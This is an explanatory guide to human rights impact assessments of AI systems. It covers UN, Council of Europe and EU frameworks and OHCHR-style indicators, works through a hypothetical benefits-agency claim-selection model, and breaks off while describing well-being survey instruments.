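# Human rights impact assessments for AI systems: which socioeconomic indicators to use and what data they require

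## What a human rights impact assessment is and when one is required

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how an activity or system affects, or could affect, human rights. Mining companies, development banks and trade negotiators commissioned such studies well before anyone applied the method to software. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the assessor has to work out whom the system sorts, scores or informs, what then happens to those people, and whether they still get what they are entitled to. Assessors can count or survey much of this, such as income lost, weeks waited, appeals won and medical appointments missed, which explains the interest in socioeconomic indicators. Before treating these measurements as evidence about human rights, the assessor has to establish from the law which right is at stake and who has the duty to uphold it.

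### Rights and who owes them

In law, human rights are entitlements that states have bound themselves to honour. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 lists these rights, and two treaties of 1966 made them binding on the states that ratify the treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as privacy, free expression and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers social security, health, education, work and an adequate standard of living, and most socioeconomic indicators relate to the rights in this covenant. The three texts together form the International Bill of Human Rights. In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights covers much of the same ground, which is why EU statutes use the term "fundamental rights".

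On the usual reading, a state must respect a right (not interfere with it), protect it (stop others from interfering) and fulfil it (take positive steps, such as running a benefits system). A state may realise economic and social rights progressively, as far as its resources allow, but it may not discriminate in the meantime.

The obligation is owed to rightsholders, meaning anyone whose rights the system may affect, whether or not they use it. With AI, the people affected are often not the users. For example, a caseworker uses a scoring model, while the claimant waiting for the money and the claimant's children may never learn that the model exists.

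Companies are not parties to the treaties, so the main standard for them is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, every company, whatever its size, has a responsibility to respect human rights by not infringing them and by dealing with the harm it is involved in. This responsibility covers all the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. It is an expectation about conduct and is separate from legal liability, which national law still largely defines.

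According to the official commentary, a company may also promote human rights, but doing so does not offset a failure to respect rights elsewhere in its operations. Average well-being can therefore rise among the people a product reaches while the company falls short of its responsibility towards some of them. An assessor who reports only the average will miss this failure.

### What the Guiding Principles expect of a company

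Principles 17 to 20 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights describe human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for its effects on human rights. An impact assessment is the part of this process in which the company finds those effects.

Under Principle 17, due diligence covers harm that a company causes or contributes to, as well as harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship. It therefore applies to a firm that sells a model to a government, even though the government makes the decisions. The commentary recommends starting early because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. For example, if the contract for an AI system gives the buyer no access to the model's error records, the buyer will struggle with later measurements.

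Under Principle 18, the company identifies actual and potential harm, drawing on human rights expertise and meaningful consultation with the groups it may affect. According to the commentary, the company usually reviews the human rights situation before the activity begins, identifies who may be affected, lists the relevant standards, and projects how the activity could harm those people. It should consult them directly and allow for language and other barriers. If it cannot consult them directly, it may consult independent experts or civil society groups instead.

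Under Principle 19, someone at the right level must have responsibility for the findings and a budget to act on them. A company that causes a harm should stop. If it contributes to a harm, it should end its contribution and use whatever leverage it has over the others involved. If its only link to the harm is a business relationship, what it should do depends on its leverage, how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to the company, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

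The Guiding Principles do not mention indicators by name until Principle 20. Under the text reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 20*, a company should track whether its response is working, using suitable qualitative and quantitative indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people. Strictly, this wording covers only tracking the response, but a company that did not measure the harm before responding cannot tell whether its response reduced it. In practice, companies should therefore choose indicators at the start, during the assessment.

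### The phases of an assessment

Manuals divide the assessment differently. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics advice note for EU-funded researchers, puts planning, scoping and risk identification under one heading and risk analysis and management under another. A finer division has five phases: scoping, data collection and context analysis, impact analysis, mitigation, and monitoring.

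A hypothetical example shows how a human rights impact assessment works. A benefits agency handles claims from 200,000 eligible people a year. It plans to introduce a model that selects claims for investigation, and it will hold payment on each selected claim until an official finishes investigating it.

During scoping, the agency describes what the model is for and which rights it could affect. The most obvious are the rights to social security and an adequate standard of living, followed by non-discrimination, privacy and the right to contest a decision. The agency also lists the rightsholders, including dependants and people who might stop claiming for fear of an investigation. Finally, it decides whether to assess the model alone or together with the payment hold. Assessing the model alone would be a mistake, because when the model wrongly selects someone, most of the harm comes from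 the hold.

Next the agency gathers data and studies the context. It needs a baseline from before the system is introduced, covering how many claims officials check, how long people wait, and how many checks find nothing wrong. Interviews matter as much as records for understanding the context, because claims databases don't show whether claimants have savings to fall back on, whether they can manage an appeal, or whether earlier anti-fraud campaigns affected some groups more harshly.

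In the impact analysis, the agency matches the expected or observed changes to the rights it listed. It asks who bears each change, how serious the change is, and whether the model caused it. In the mitigation phase, the agency might keep paying people during a check, limit how long a payment can be held, offer emergency payments, or decide against using the model. During monitoring, it repeats the measurements on a schedule and runs a complaints channel. If the results differ from its predictions, it returns to an earlier phase.

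The evidence available for an assessment depends on when it is done. Before deployment, the system has not yet harmed anyone, so the agency projects harm from its own records, a trial on past claims, the experience of similar agencies, and claimants' accounts. After deployment, the agency can observe what happened to people. The Guiding Principles call for prevention or mitigation of potential harm and remedy for harm that has already occurred. The commentary to Principle 18 recommends assessing before a new activity, before major changes, when the surrounding situation shifts, and periodically in between.

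An assessment after the fact can't replace the earlier one, mainly because some of the data can't be collected later. The agency can look up old payment dates at any time, but if it skips the baseline survey, it will have no record of whether last year's claimants were behind on the rent.

### Severity, probability and the HUDERIA guidance

Any assessment of a real system will find more possible harms than the assessor can address at once, so the method needs a way to rank them by severity. Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends on an impact's scale, its scope and how hard it is to remedy. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has adapted these terms to AI in guidance known as HUDERIA. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines them as follows.

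- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. A three-week hold on a benefit is an annoyance to a claimant with savings and may mean going without food for one who has none.
- **Scope** is the number of people affected together with the time frame of the impact.
- **Reversibility** is how far one can restore people to the situation they were in before, or to an equivalent one. The agency can pay arrears in full. It cannot undo an eviction that took place while the money was on hold.
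- **Probability** is the likelihood that the harm will occur. It stands apart from severity, which is made up of the other three.

A footnote in the guidance describes a related measure, a group's level of exposure, which is the proportion of its members whom the system harms. This can rank groups differently from a headcount, because a small minority may account for few of the total cases even when most of its members are harmed. The footnote's example, people of low socioeconomic status and a model that allocates public benefits, is close to the invented case. HUDERIA leaves users to decide how to combine the variables into a ranking, but reminds them to consider grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many.

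The first of the HUDERIA Methodology's four elements is a context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The team scopes the system, looks for risk factors in its intended application, design and deployment, maps the rights it might affect, and decides how much further scrutiny it needs. The guidance describes risk factors as conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, not as causes. The team also considers "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all. One is whether existing methods would handle the problem better, given the risk that AI would add. For the benefits agency, this means comparing the model with how officials pick claims now and with random checks.

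The second element is stakeholder engagement. The team identifies who is affected and who has least influence over the system, considers how its own background limits what it sees, sets objectives, chooses a method of engagement and carries it out. In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team returns to the harms from the first round, works out how each could occur, and rates it on the four variables. The fourth is a mitigation plan with an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people harmed, and compensate them where nothing else is possible or effective. Periodic review continues until the system is retired.

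HUDERIA is not legally binding, and it is not an aid to interpreting the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. States that join the treaty must manage such risks but may do so by other means. Users of HUDERIA may reorder its elements, apply only some of them, or decide to leave out engagement with affected people, which makes its guidance on engagement noticeably weaker than Principle 18. In a statement on the EU's AI rules, ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, called stakeholder engagement essential. This stricter view is more convincing for choosing indicators, because claimants know which consequences of a late payment are worth measuring, and the agency's database holds few of them.

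The supporting material, called the HUDERIA Model, is still incomplete. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the Methodology on 26 February 2025 and the first part of the Model, the COBRA resources, on 25 February 2026. In that part, Resources A, B and C list risk factors, and Resources E and F list areas of concern and sectors. The drafters considered a Resource D but left it out. A later committee text from the Council of Europe (2026) still listed the modules on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities as future work, and the committee's terms of reference set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for both.

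The COBRA resources illustrate moderate reach with a job-screening tool that handles 10,000 applicants a year, large reach with an insurer's model covering 1.2 million people, and very large reach with an identity platform for more than 50 million. The invented agency, at 200,000, would fall between moderate and large. These figures measure how many people a system reaches, not how many it harms. HUDERIA lets the authority or project team choose between qualitative and quantitative methods for assessing harm.

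### Where EU law requires an assessment

Two EU statutes turn assessment into a duty. The older is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Their providers must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, algorithms included. There are four categories of risk:

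- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being.

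The last category explicitly covers well-being and health, so an assessor does not have to derive them from another right. Providers must consider the severity and probability of each risk and how their recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices influence it. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and they must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 34 does not prescribe a metric, and each report that a platform publishes has to be judged individually.

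The benefits agency does not run such a platform. Its duty would come from Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A deployer is the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from the provider, which develops it or has it developed. The Commission's first draft of the Act did not include this assessment. The European Parliament introduced it in June 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*.

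According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, public bodies and private entities that provide public services must assess the high-risk systems they use, except those listed under critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only if they use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An agency that uses AI to look for false benefit claims probably could not rely on the Act's exemption for detecting financial fraud, because that exemption applies only to the creditworthiness category. The Act's high-risk list has a separate entry, with no fraud exemption, for systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The agency could argue that selecting a claim for a check does not evaluate eligibility, but that argument is hard to sustain when the selection stops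 the payment.

The assessment must contain six things: the process in which the deployer will use the system; the period and frequency of use; the categories of people and groups likely to be affected; the specific risks of harm to them; the arrangements for human oversight; and the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a complaints mechanism. The duty applies to the first use of a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out, must update the information when one of the six elements changes, and must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Unlike the DSA, Article 27 does not impose a yearly cycle, so a deployer that measures nothing is unlikely to notice when an update is due.

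The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. Deployers now have until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). With that announcement, the Commission published a draft of the template, a questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in, and a draft notice explaining who must do the assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission's AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try it on one of their own systems.

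Article 27 does not require a deployer to measure anything about the people affected. Its six items require descriptions, and the only quantities they include are the period and frequency of use. The agency could arguably comply by naming "benefit claimants" without counting them, and by listing "delayed payment" without estimating how long the delay lasts or how many people it affects. The draft template has the same six-part structure. The Commission's announcement mentions questions that guide deployers through the assessment but does not mention baselines or measured indicators, so it is unclear whether any of the questions requires a figure.

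Early practice suggests that few deployers will volunteer measurable indicators of harm. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the completed template. Its summary of pilot exercises reports that they lacked measurable indicators of harm, clear methods and effective mitigation plans, and that affected groups took little or no part. The private sector in particular tended to define the scope narrowly. These pilots took place before the duty applied and before an official template existed, so they are evidence of deployers' starting point, which a good final template could still improve.

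A data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which many deployers will already have, is too narrow to be relabelled as a human rights impact assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a DPIA where processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, so it covers only the risks of that processing. Karathanasis argues in *The FRIA in EU AI Act* that a FRIA is broader and also covers systems that process no personal data. The two overlap enough that a deployer can reuse material from one in the other. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, combines them in one document but has the deployer decide separately whether each is necessary. An ethics assessment uses principles such as fairness or beneficence, which an organisation or review board chooses and may trade against each other,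 whereas an HRIA starts from rights that the law already defines and that somebody already has a duty to uphold. In the invented case, a DPIA would examine whether the agency may use claimants' records in the model and how well it protects those records, and an ethics board might weigh the fraud prevented against the hardship caused. The HRIA has to establish how long people went without money they were owed and how that affected them.

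## Turning a right into indicators

In human rights work, an indicator is specific information about a condition, in numbers or words, that an assessor can relate to a human rights standard. A few indicators, such as the number of reported forced evictions, exist only for human rights work. Most are ordinary statistics, like mortality rates, that someone has connected to a right. Making that connection is the difficult part. A benefits agency already has hundreds of figures about its claims, and an assessor who starts from them will tend to pick the ones the agency needs to run its operations, such as claims processed per day.

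The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) has a method that starts from the law instead. It built the method for the UN treaty bodies, the expert committees that review how states carry out their human rights treaties. These committees wanted to make better use of the statistics in states' reports. OHCHR's *Report on Indicators for Monitoring Compliance with International Human Rights Instruments* (2006) included sample tables for four rights. After consulting experts and holding workshops with national officials, OHCHR extended the tables to twelve rights, including social security, in its *Report on Indicators for Promoting and Monitoring the Implementation of Human Rights* (2008). OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012) is the full manual.

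### Finding the attributes of a right

Treaty articles are usually too general to measure. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, for example, recognises "the right of everyone to social security, including social insurance" without further detail. The detail is in the general comments, where treaty bodies publish their interpretations of rights. The assessor therefore starts by reading the treaties and general comments together and drawing up a short list of attributes, the distinct things that the right consists of.

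OHCHR says the list of attributes for a right should cover the whole legal standard, be short, and have no overlapping items. About four attributes were enough for most of the rights the office worked on. For the right to social security, it chose income security for workers, affordable access to health care, support for families and dependants, and targeted social assistance.

These four attributes follow the branches of a national welfare system, so they suit a government reporting on the whole system. They are less suited to the invented benefits agency, which runs only one scheme. Nearly everything it does would probably fall under targeted social assistance, and an assessor using that single attribute could not distinguish a benefit that is too low from one that arrives too late. The assessor has to return to the general comment and divide the right into narrower attributes.

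The relevant text is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 19* (2008). Four of its provisions bear directly on a payment hold:

- Benefits must be adequate in amount and duration, so that people can afford what they need to realise their other rights (paragraph 22).
- The authorities may withdraw, reduce or suspend a benefit only on reasonable grounds that national law provides for, and with due process (paragraph 24).
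- People have a right to clear and transparent information about their entitlements (paragraph 26).
- Benefits should arrive in a timely manner (paragraph 27).

These give the agency four attributes: adequacy, fair suspension, information and timeliness. Paragraph 29 also bans direct and indirect discrimination, in law or in fact. OHCHR treats non-discrimination as a norm that applies to all rights, so it is not a fifth attribute. The assessor applies it by reporting every indicator separately for each group, which is called disaggregation.

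The assessor can use general headings such as adequacy and accessibility as attributes of the right to social security, because the committee has already interpreted them for that right. OHCHR advises against using such headings because they need a separate interpretation for each right and do not fit most civil and political rights, but these problems arise when an office is designing one template for all rights.

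### Structural, process and outcome indicators

For each attribute, the assessor then writes three types of indicators. Structural indicators measure the duty-bearer's commitments, such as laws, policies and institutions. Process indicators measure what it does to carry out those commitments. Outcome indicators measure what people experience.

OHCHR sorts indicators into structural, process and outcome categories. It chose this over sorting them by the state's duties to respect, protect and fulfil a right, partly because one statistic often reflects more than one duty, and partly because development policy officials already used the three categories.

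A process indicator should link a commitment to a result. In one of OHCHR's examples from the right to health, the structural indicator is the time frame and coverage of a national policy on child health and nutrition, the process indicator is the proportion of schoolchildren taught about health and nutrition, and the outcome indicator is the proportion of children under five who are underweight. OHCHR also prefers process indicators that measure what an effort delivered over those that measure what it cost, because a region that spends less per person sometimes gets better results. For the benefits agency, the number of claimants who received an explanation is therefore a better indicator than the budget for writing to them.

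The method gives the agency three linked indicators for fair suspension. The structural indicator is whether a rule limits the grounds for a hold and its length, when the rule took effect, and which claims it covers. The process indicator is the share of affected claimants who received reasons and instructions for contesting the hold before their payment stopped. The outcome indicator is the share of eligible claimants whose payment the agency held. Together, these indicators can help show whether the agency follows the rule and what to fix if eligible claimants have their payments held.

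Whether an indicator measures process or outcome depends on the right. OHCHR counts health insurance coverage as a process indicator for the right to health but as an outcome indicator for the right to social security. A late payment is an outcome for social security but a step towards an outcome for the right to food. How each indicator is classified matters less than having, for each attribute, at least one outcome indicator closely tied to people's enjoyment of the right.

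OHCHR warns that outcome indicators such as life expectancy often move slowly, because they combine the effects of many processes over years. This applies less to outcomes close to the decision under study. A held payment appears in the agency's records the same day, whereas any resulting change in someone's health may take months to appear and will have other causes too.

### Policy, process and impact for companies

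OHCHR wrote its framework for states. The Danish Institute for Human Rights adapts it to companies under the headings policy, process and impact, as described in *Phase 2* of its guide to assessing digital products and services (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020). A company does not pass laws or ratify treaties, so the structural indicators become questions about its own commitments, such as the date and coverage of its human rights policy. Process indicators measure its efforts, for example whether it has a grievance mechanism and tells people how to use it. Impact indicators show whether those efforts worked.

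The benefits case needs both versions because the agency is a public body and the firm that supplies the model is a company. For the firm, a policy indicator could be whether the contract requires it to give the agency the model's error records, and a process indicator could be the share of reported errors it corrects within an agreed time. The firm's impact indicator is the same as the agency's outcome indicator, since both organisations contribute to the same held payments.

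Kernell and Veiberg's sample impact indicators include one close to this case, the percentage increase in discrimination complaints since a public administration introduced automated decisions. It is cheap and easy to understand, but risky to use alone. Complaints rise when harm rises, and also when a campaign tells people how to complain. They can stay at zero when nobody knows that a model chose their claim. Kernell and Veiberg point out that people may be unable to recognise discrimination in an algorithm that scores their credit risk. A complaints figure is more useful next to an indicator that does not depend on victims noticing the harm, such as the share of each group whose payments the agency held.

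### An indicator table for the benefits case

An indicator needs documentation to be usable. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2011) lists what should accompany each one: its definition and rationale, how to compute it, the data source, the levels of disaggregation, how often it appears, and its limitations. The table below is a short version for the invented agency.

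| Indicator and definition | Numerator | Denominator | Groups | Source | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments held** (outcome, lead indicator): share of eligible claimants whose payment the agency held | Eligible claimants with at least one hold in the year | All eligible claimants in the year (200,000) | Sex, age, disability, first language, region, children in household | Payment and case records | Monthly; final yearly figure once checks close |
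| **Long holds** (outcome, timeliness): share of held claimants who waited beyond the time limit | Eligible claimants whose hold exceeded the limit | Eligible claimants with a hold | As above | Payment records | Monthly |
| **Essentials missed** (outcome, adequacy): share of held claimants who went without food, heating or medicine | Surveyed eligible claimants who report this during a hold | All surveyed eligible claimants with a hold | As above, where numbers allow | Claimant survey | Twice a year |
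| **Reasons given** (process, information and fair suspension): share of claimants told why and how to contest | Claimants who received both before payment stopped | All claimants with a hold | First language, disability, age | Sample of case files | Quarterly |
| **Challenges decided in time** (process, fair suspension) | Challenges decided within the limit | Challenges due for decision in the period | As for payments held | Appeals records | Quarterly |
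| **Rule on holds** (structural, fair suspension): extent of a binding limit on grounds and length | Benefit types that the rule covers | Benefit types on which the agency uses the model | Not applicable | Law and agency policy | Yearly and at each change |

The lead indicator counts only eligible people because they went without money they were owed. A hold on a false claim does not deprive anyone of an entitlement, though it may raise due process questions, which the "reasons given" row covers.

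The indicator that measures the right is the share of eligible claimants whose payments are held, because it shows how likely an eligible person is to lose a payment for a while. Agencies and suppliers often prefer to report the share of checks that find nothing wrong, which measures how well the agency uses its investigators' time. Suppose, for illustration, that each person makes one claim, and that officials used to check 2,000 claims a year and found 1,200 of them (60%) valid. With the model, the agency checks 8,000 claims a year and finds 4,000 (50%) valid. The agency could fairly call this better targeting, but the number of eligible people whose payments it held has risen from 1,200 to 4,000, or from 0.6% to 2% of all eligible claimants.

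The notes on the lead indicator should state its limitations. The agency does not know whether a held claimant was eligible until the check ends, so recent months will look better than they were. Some people give up during the check, and the agency never finds out whether they were eligible. It should report them separately, because leaving them out would make the figure look better each time a claimant gave up. If the agency rejects a claim and loses on appeal, it has to go back and count that person as eligible. The indicator also counts a two-day hold the same as a three-month hold, so the table has a separate row for long holds.

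Changes in a ratio can also be misleading. OHCHR gives the example of the ratio of girls to boys in primary school, which may rise because more girls enrol or because boys drop out. In the benefits case, the share of payments held would fall if the people most likely to face a check stopped claiming. The agency should therefore publish the number of payments held and the total number of payments as well as the percentage.

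### Tests for choosing indicators

The method can produce dozens of candidate indicators, so somebody has to decide which to keep. In 2006 OHCHR wanted indicators to be relevant, valid, reliable, simple, timely and few in number. It also wanted them to use objective information that can be disaggregated and compared over time and between places. It suggested considering what else the money for data collection could have bought. For an AI system, the tests below need to include two more: whether the indicator is sensitive to the system and whether the people affected accept it.

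- Link to a right: can the assessor name the attribute that the indicator measures, and the legal text behind it?
- Sensitivity to the system: would the figure change noticeably if the system harmed people, or stopped harming them?
- Validity: does it measure what its name promises?
- Timeliness: will the figure arrive while the agency can still act on it?
- Disaggregation: can the agency report it for the groups most at risk?
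- Cost: is the information worth the money and the claimants' time?
- Acceptance: do the people affected agree that it describes something that matters to them?

OHCHR had little need for a sensitivity test because it was tracking whole countries, but an assessor of a single system does need one. For example, OHCHR's table for social security includes the proportion of people below the national poverty line before and after social transfers. This indicator is closely linked to the right, since the committee describes poverty reduction as an important role of social security. But even if all 4,000 eligible people from the arithmetic above fell below the poverty line for the whole year, the national rate in a country of 10 million would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. At a poverty rate of 15%, a survey with a simple random sample of 10,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.7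 points in either direction, roughly seventeen times that increase.

The real effect would probably be even smaller, because if the agency pays the arrears within the same year, the claimant's annual income is the same as it would have been without the hold. A statistic based on annual income cannot show six weeks without money, however large the survey. The agency could truthfully report that poverty had not risen and would have learned nothing about its model. National poverty figures are useful as context, such as for estimating how many claimants live so close to the poverty line that one missed payment would hurt them.

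Another common mistake is to choose indicators that measure only the system's performance. The model's accuracy on past cases and the number of claims processed per day respond quickly to any change in the system, but neither measures an attribute of the right to social security, so both belong in the engineering team's reports.

An indicator that fails either the link or the sensitivity test cannot serve as evidence of the system's impact. The remaining tests involve compromises. Payment records are complete and can be obtained cheaply and quickly, but they contain nothing about hardship. A survey can measure hardship directly, but it costs more, takes longer and may include too few people from a small minority to report a separate figure for them. The table includes both kinds of source because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Even when an indicator passes the sensitivity test,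 proving that the model caused a change requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model.

Acceptance can change what gets measured, though assessors can easily treat it as a courtesy at the end of the process. OHCHR describes how residents of the Seven Towers apartment complex in Northern Ireland, working with civil society organisations, developed six indicators to support their claim that the state had violated their right to adequate housing. The residents generated the data themselves. The responsible minister committed to meeting the benchmarks they suggested, and they then monitored whether the minister met them. The residents lived in the same buildings and already knew one another, an advantage that benefit claimants lack. The agency would have to find claimants, pay for their time and show them draft indicators before settling the list. Claimants might well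 ask the agency to count days without money instead of "average processing time", which for an official may begin only when someone opens the file.

### Benchmarks and progressive realisation

Suppose the agency finds that it held the payments of 2% of eligible claimants. To decide whether that is acceptable, it needs a benchmark, the standard for judging a measurement. The baseline cannot serve as the benchmark. Kernell and Veiberg warn against treating the existing situation as a neutral point of comparison that makes any product acceptable as long as it does not make things worse. If officials were already stopping payments without giving reasons, a model that does so at the same rate matches the baseline but still falls short of the benchmark.

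Benchmarks are harder to set for rights that states may realise progressively, as their resources allow. A poor country does not breach the covenant merely by paying lower pensions than a rich one, but it must keep making progress, so it needs targets with dates. In OHCHR's example, a government might aim to vaccinate 90% of one-year-olds, or to raise coverage by ten percentage points over a set period. Missing such a target is not enough to prove a breach, and OHCHR says that doing so takes further investigation, including review by a court or similar body.

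Some obligations take effect at once, however, so the agency has to separate the indicators that must meet their benchmarks immediately from those that can improve over time. It may not discriminate while it waits for a larger budget. It also cannot plausibly treat explaining a hold to the claimant as a long-term goal, so the benchmark for "reasons given" should be 100% from the first day. The agency has more room to improve its speed gradually, and it might commit to shortening its time limit as it trains more investigators. For the lead indicator, human rights law sets no percentage but requires reasonable grounds and due process for every suspension. Somebody therefore has to examine why the agency held those payments before judging whether a figure of 2% is acceptable.

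For whole countries, researchers have tried to turn "as resources allow" into a number. The best-known attempt is the Social and Economic Rights Fulfillment (SERF) Index, which the scholars Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Terra Lawson-Remer and Susan Randolph introduced in 2009. They take an indicator such as the percentage of children who complete school and plot it against national income per head. The best results that countries have achieved at each level of income form a curve, the achievement possibilities frontier. A country's score is the distance it has covered from a minimum value, the floor, to the frontier at its own income:

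score = 100 × (actual value − floor) ÷ (frontier value at that income − floor)

A country with an actual value of 70, a floor of 40 and a frontier of 90 (the best value achieved at its income) has covered 30 of the 50 points available, so it scores 60%. Dividing 70 by 90 would give 78%, which is too high because it counts the 40 points that even the weakest performer has. A poorer country with the same value but a frontier of 75 would score 86%, because it has achieved more relative to its income. The full method also penalizes countries that fall short even though their income exceeds the level at which the frontier reaches its maximum.

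This approach is clever because it separates governments that cannot do better from those that could. Its weakness is that the frontier is based on other countries' results, so if every country neglects a right, the frontier is low and the scores look good. OHCHR does not support any index that ranks countries on human rights as a whole, arguing that rights are absolute standards and that relative benchmarks would dilute them. It accepts comparisons on a few specific rights at a time.

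The index is poorly suited to assessing a single AI system. A frontier requires comparable results from many units with known resources, and nobody has such data for benefits agencies that use models to select claims. The inputs are also national outcomes, so they have the same sensitivity problem as the poverty rate. Most importantly, the formula measures how far a state has come in providing something, while an assessment of the model mainly needs to establish whether it takes away something people already have. A score of 60% of what resources allow might be respectable for a poor country building a school system, but it would be meaningless for an agency that stopped a claimant's rent money without grounds.

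A more modest version of the idea may still work in this setting. If the agency says it cannot afford to finish checks within two weeks, the assessor can look for agencies with similar budgets that meet that deadline.

### Numbers and testimony

Many human rights practitioners distrust indicators because they fear that numbers will displace testimony. Human rights work has traditionally relied on people's accounts of what happened to them and on legal judgement about those accounts. Once there is a table of indicators, managers tend to read it instead of the accounts. The table contains only harms that somebody thought of in advance, and a percentage leaves out how one person's hold led to a missed rent payment and then an eviction. A number can also look more objective than it is, since someone chose the definition and the denominator. An organisation under pressure may learn to improve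 the figure without improving anything else.

Headline statistics can badly mislead assessors by hiding problems that testimony reveals. Before the uprisings of 2010 and 2011, many development organisations assessed countries in North Africa and the Arab region favourably because of their economic growth and steps towards democracy. According to OHCHR, these organisations paid too little attention to growing inequality and people's unfair exclusion from jobs and social services. In the foreword to OHCHR's 2012 manual, Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner, recalled that UN human rights experts and civil society had been reporting exclusion and repression during the same period.

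OHCHR replies that indicators are meant to inform qualitative assessment and cannot replace it. Kernell and Veiberg treat an indicator as a red flag, which the assessor then investigates by talking to the people affected and to those responsible. In their example, data show that everyone has access to a grievance mechanism, but only interviews would reveal that people on low incomes cannot spare the time to use it. OHCHR also counts information expressed in words as an indicator, so a systematic record of claimants' concerns can have its own entry in the table.

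Testimony has limits as well. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, the applicants argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the school system indirectly discriminated against Roma children. Their evidence included statistics showing that a disproportionately high percentage of Roma pupils went to special schools. According to OHCHR, the court accepted these figures as prima facie evidence, which shifted the burden to the government to show that the difference had causes unrelated to ethnic origin. One pupil's account of being sent to such a school, however clear, could not have shown this pattern. Similarly, a claimant whose payments stop after a model selects her cannot tell from her own case whether payments stop more often for people like her.

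The reply correctly describes how indicators ought to work, but it does not show that organisations use them that way. A busy agency could easily publish the percentages and skip the interviews, so the procedure has to require them. The agency could commit in advance to interviewing claimants whenever the share of payments held rises, or differs between groups, by more than a stated amount. It should also interview some claimants when no figure has moved, because they may be suffering harms that the table does not cover. If several claimants describe taking out expensive loans during a hold, the assessor should add borrowing to the next survey.

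## Measuring effects on well-being

A claimant survey can include questions about missed meals, unpaid rent and how people feel about their lives. Questions about feelings also matter well beyond the benefits case, because the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to cover mental well-being in their risk assessments. Most experiments on mental well-being concern social media and chatbots.

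### What "well-being" can mean

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, updated its guidelines on the subject in 2025. The opening chapter, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divides subjective well-being into three components:

- **Life evaluation** is a considered judgement about one's life as a whole or about some part of it.
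- **Affect** is what a person feels over a specific period, such as happiness or worry yesterday.
- **Eudaimonia**, a Greek word for living well, is the sense that what one does is worthwhile, together with feelings of competence and autonomy.

An AI system can affect some aspects of well-being differently from others. An office worker whose employer assigns the interesting half of her job to an AI model may feel calmer every day but find her work less meaningful. A survey that measured only stress would record an improvement.

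The OECD recommends asking about living conditions in the same survey as subjective well-being, including income, housing, employment, health, skills, safety and social connections. People report many of these conditions themselves, but they are objective in the sense that someone else could check them. An assessor needs this information to interpret the subjective answers. For example, if life satisfaction falls among people whose rent is overdue but stays level among everyone else, the assessor can investigate whether trouble paying rent is connected to the decline.

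### Three instruments and their scoring

The most widely used question on life evaluation is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the second chapter of the OECD guidelines, puts this question first in a core set of three and recommends it for surveys with room for only one. The other two ask how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt over the past seven days.

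The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index concentrates on positive feelings. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. They rate each of the five items from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The assessor adds up the answers and multiplies by 4, for a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 scores 40. Clinicians often treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression.

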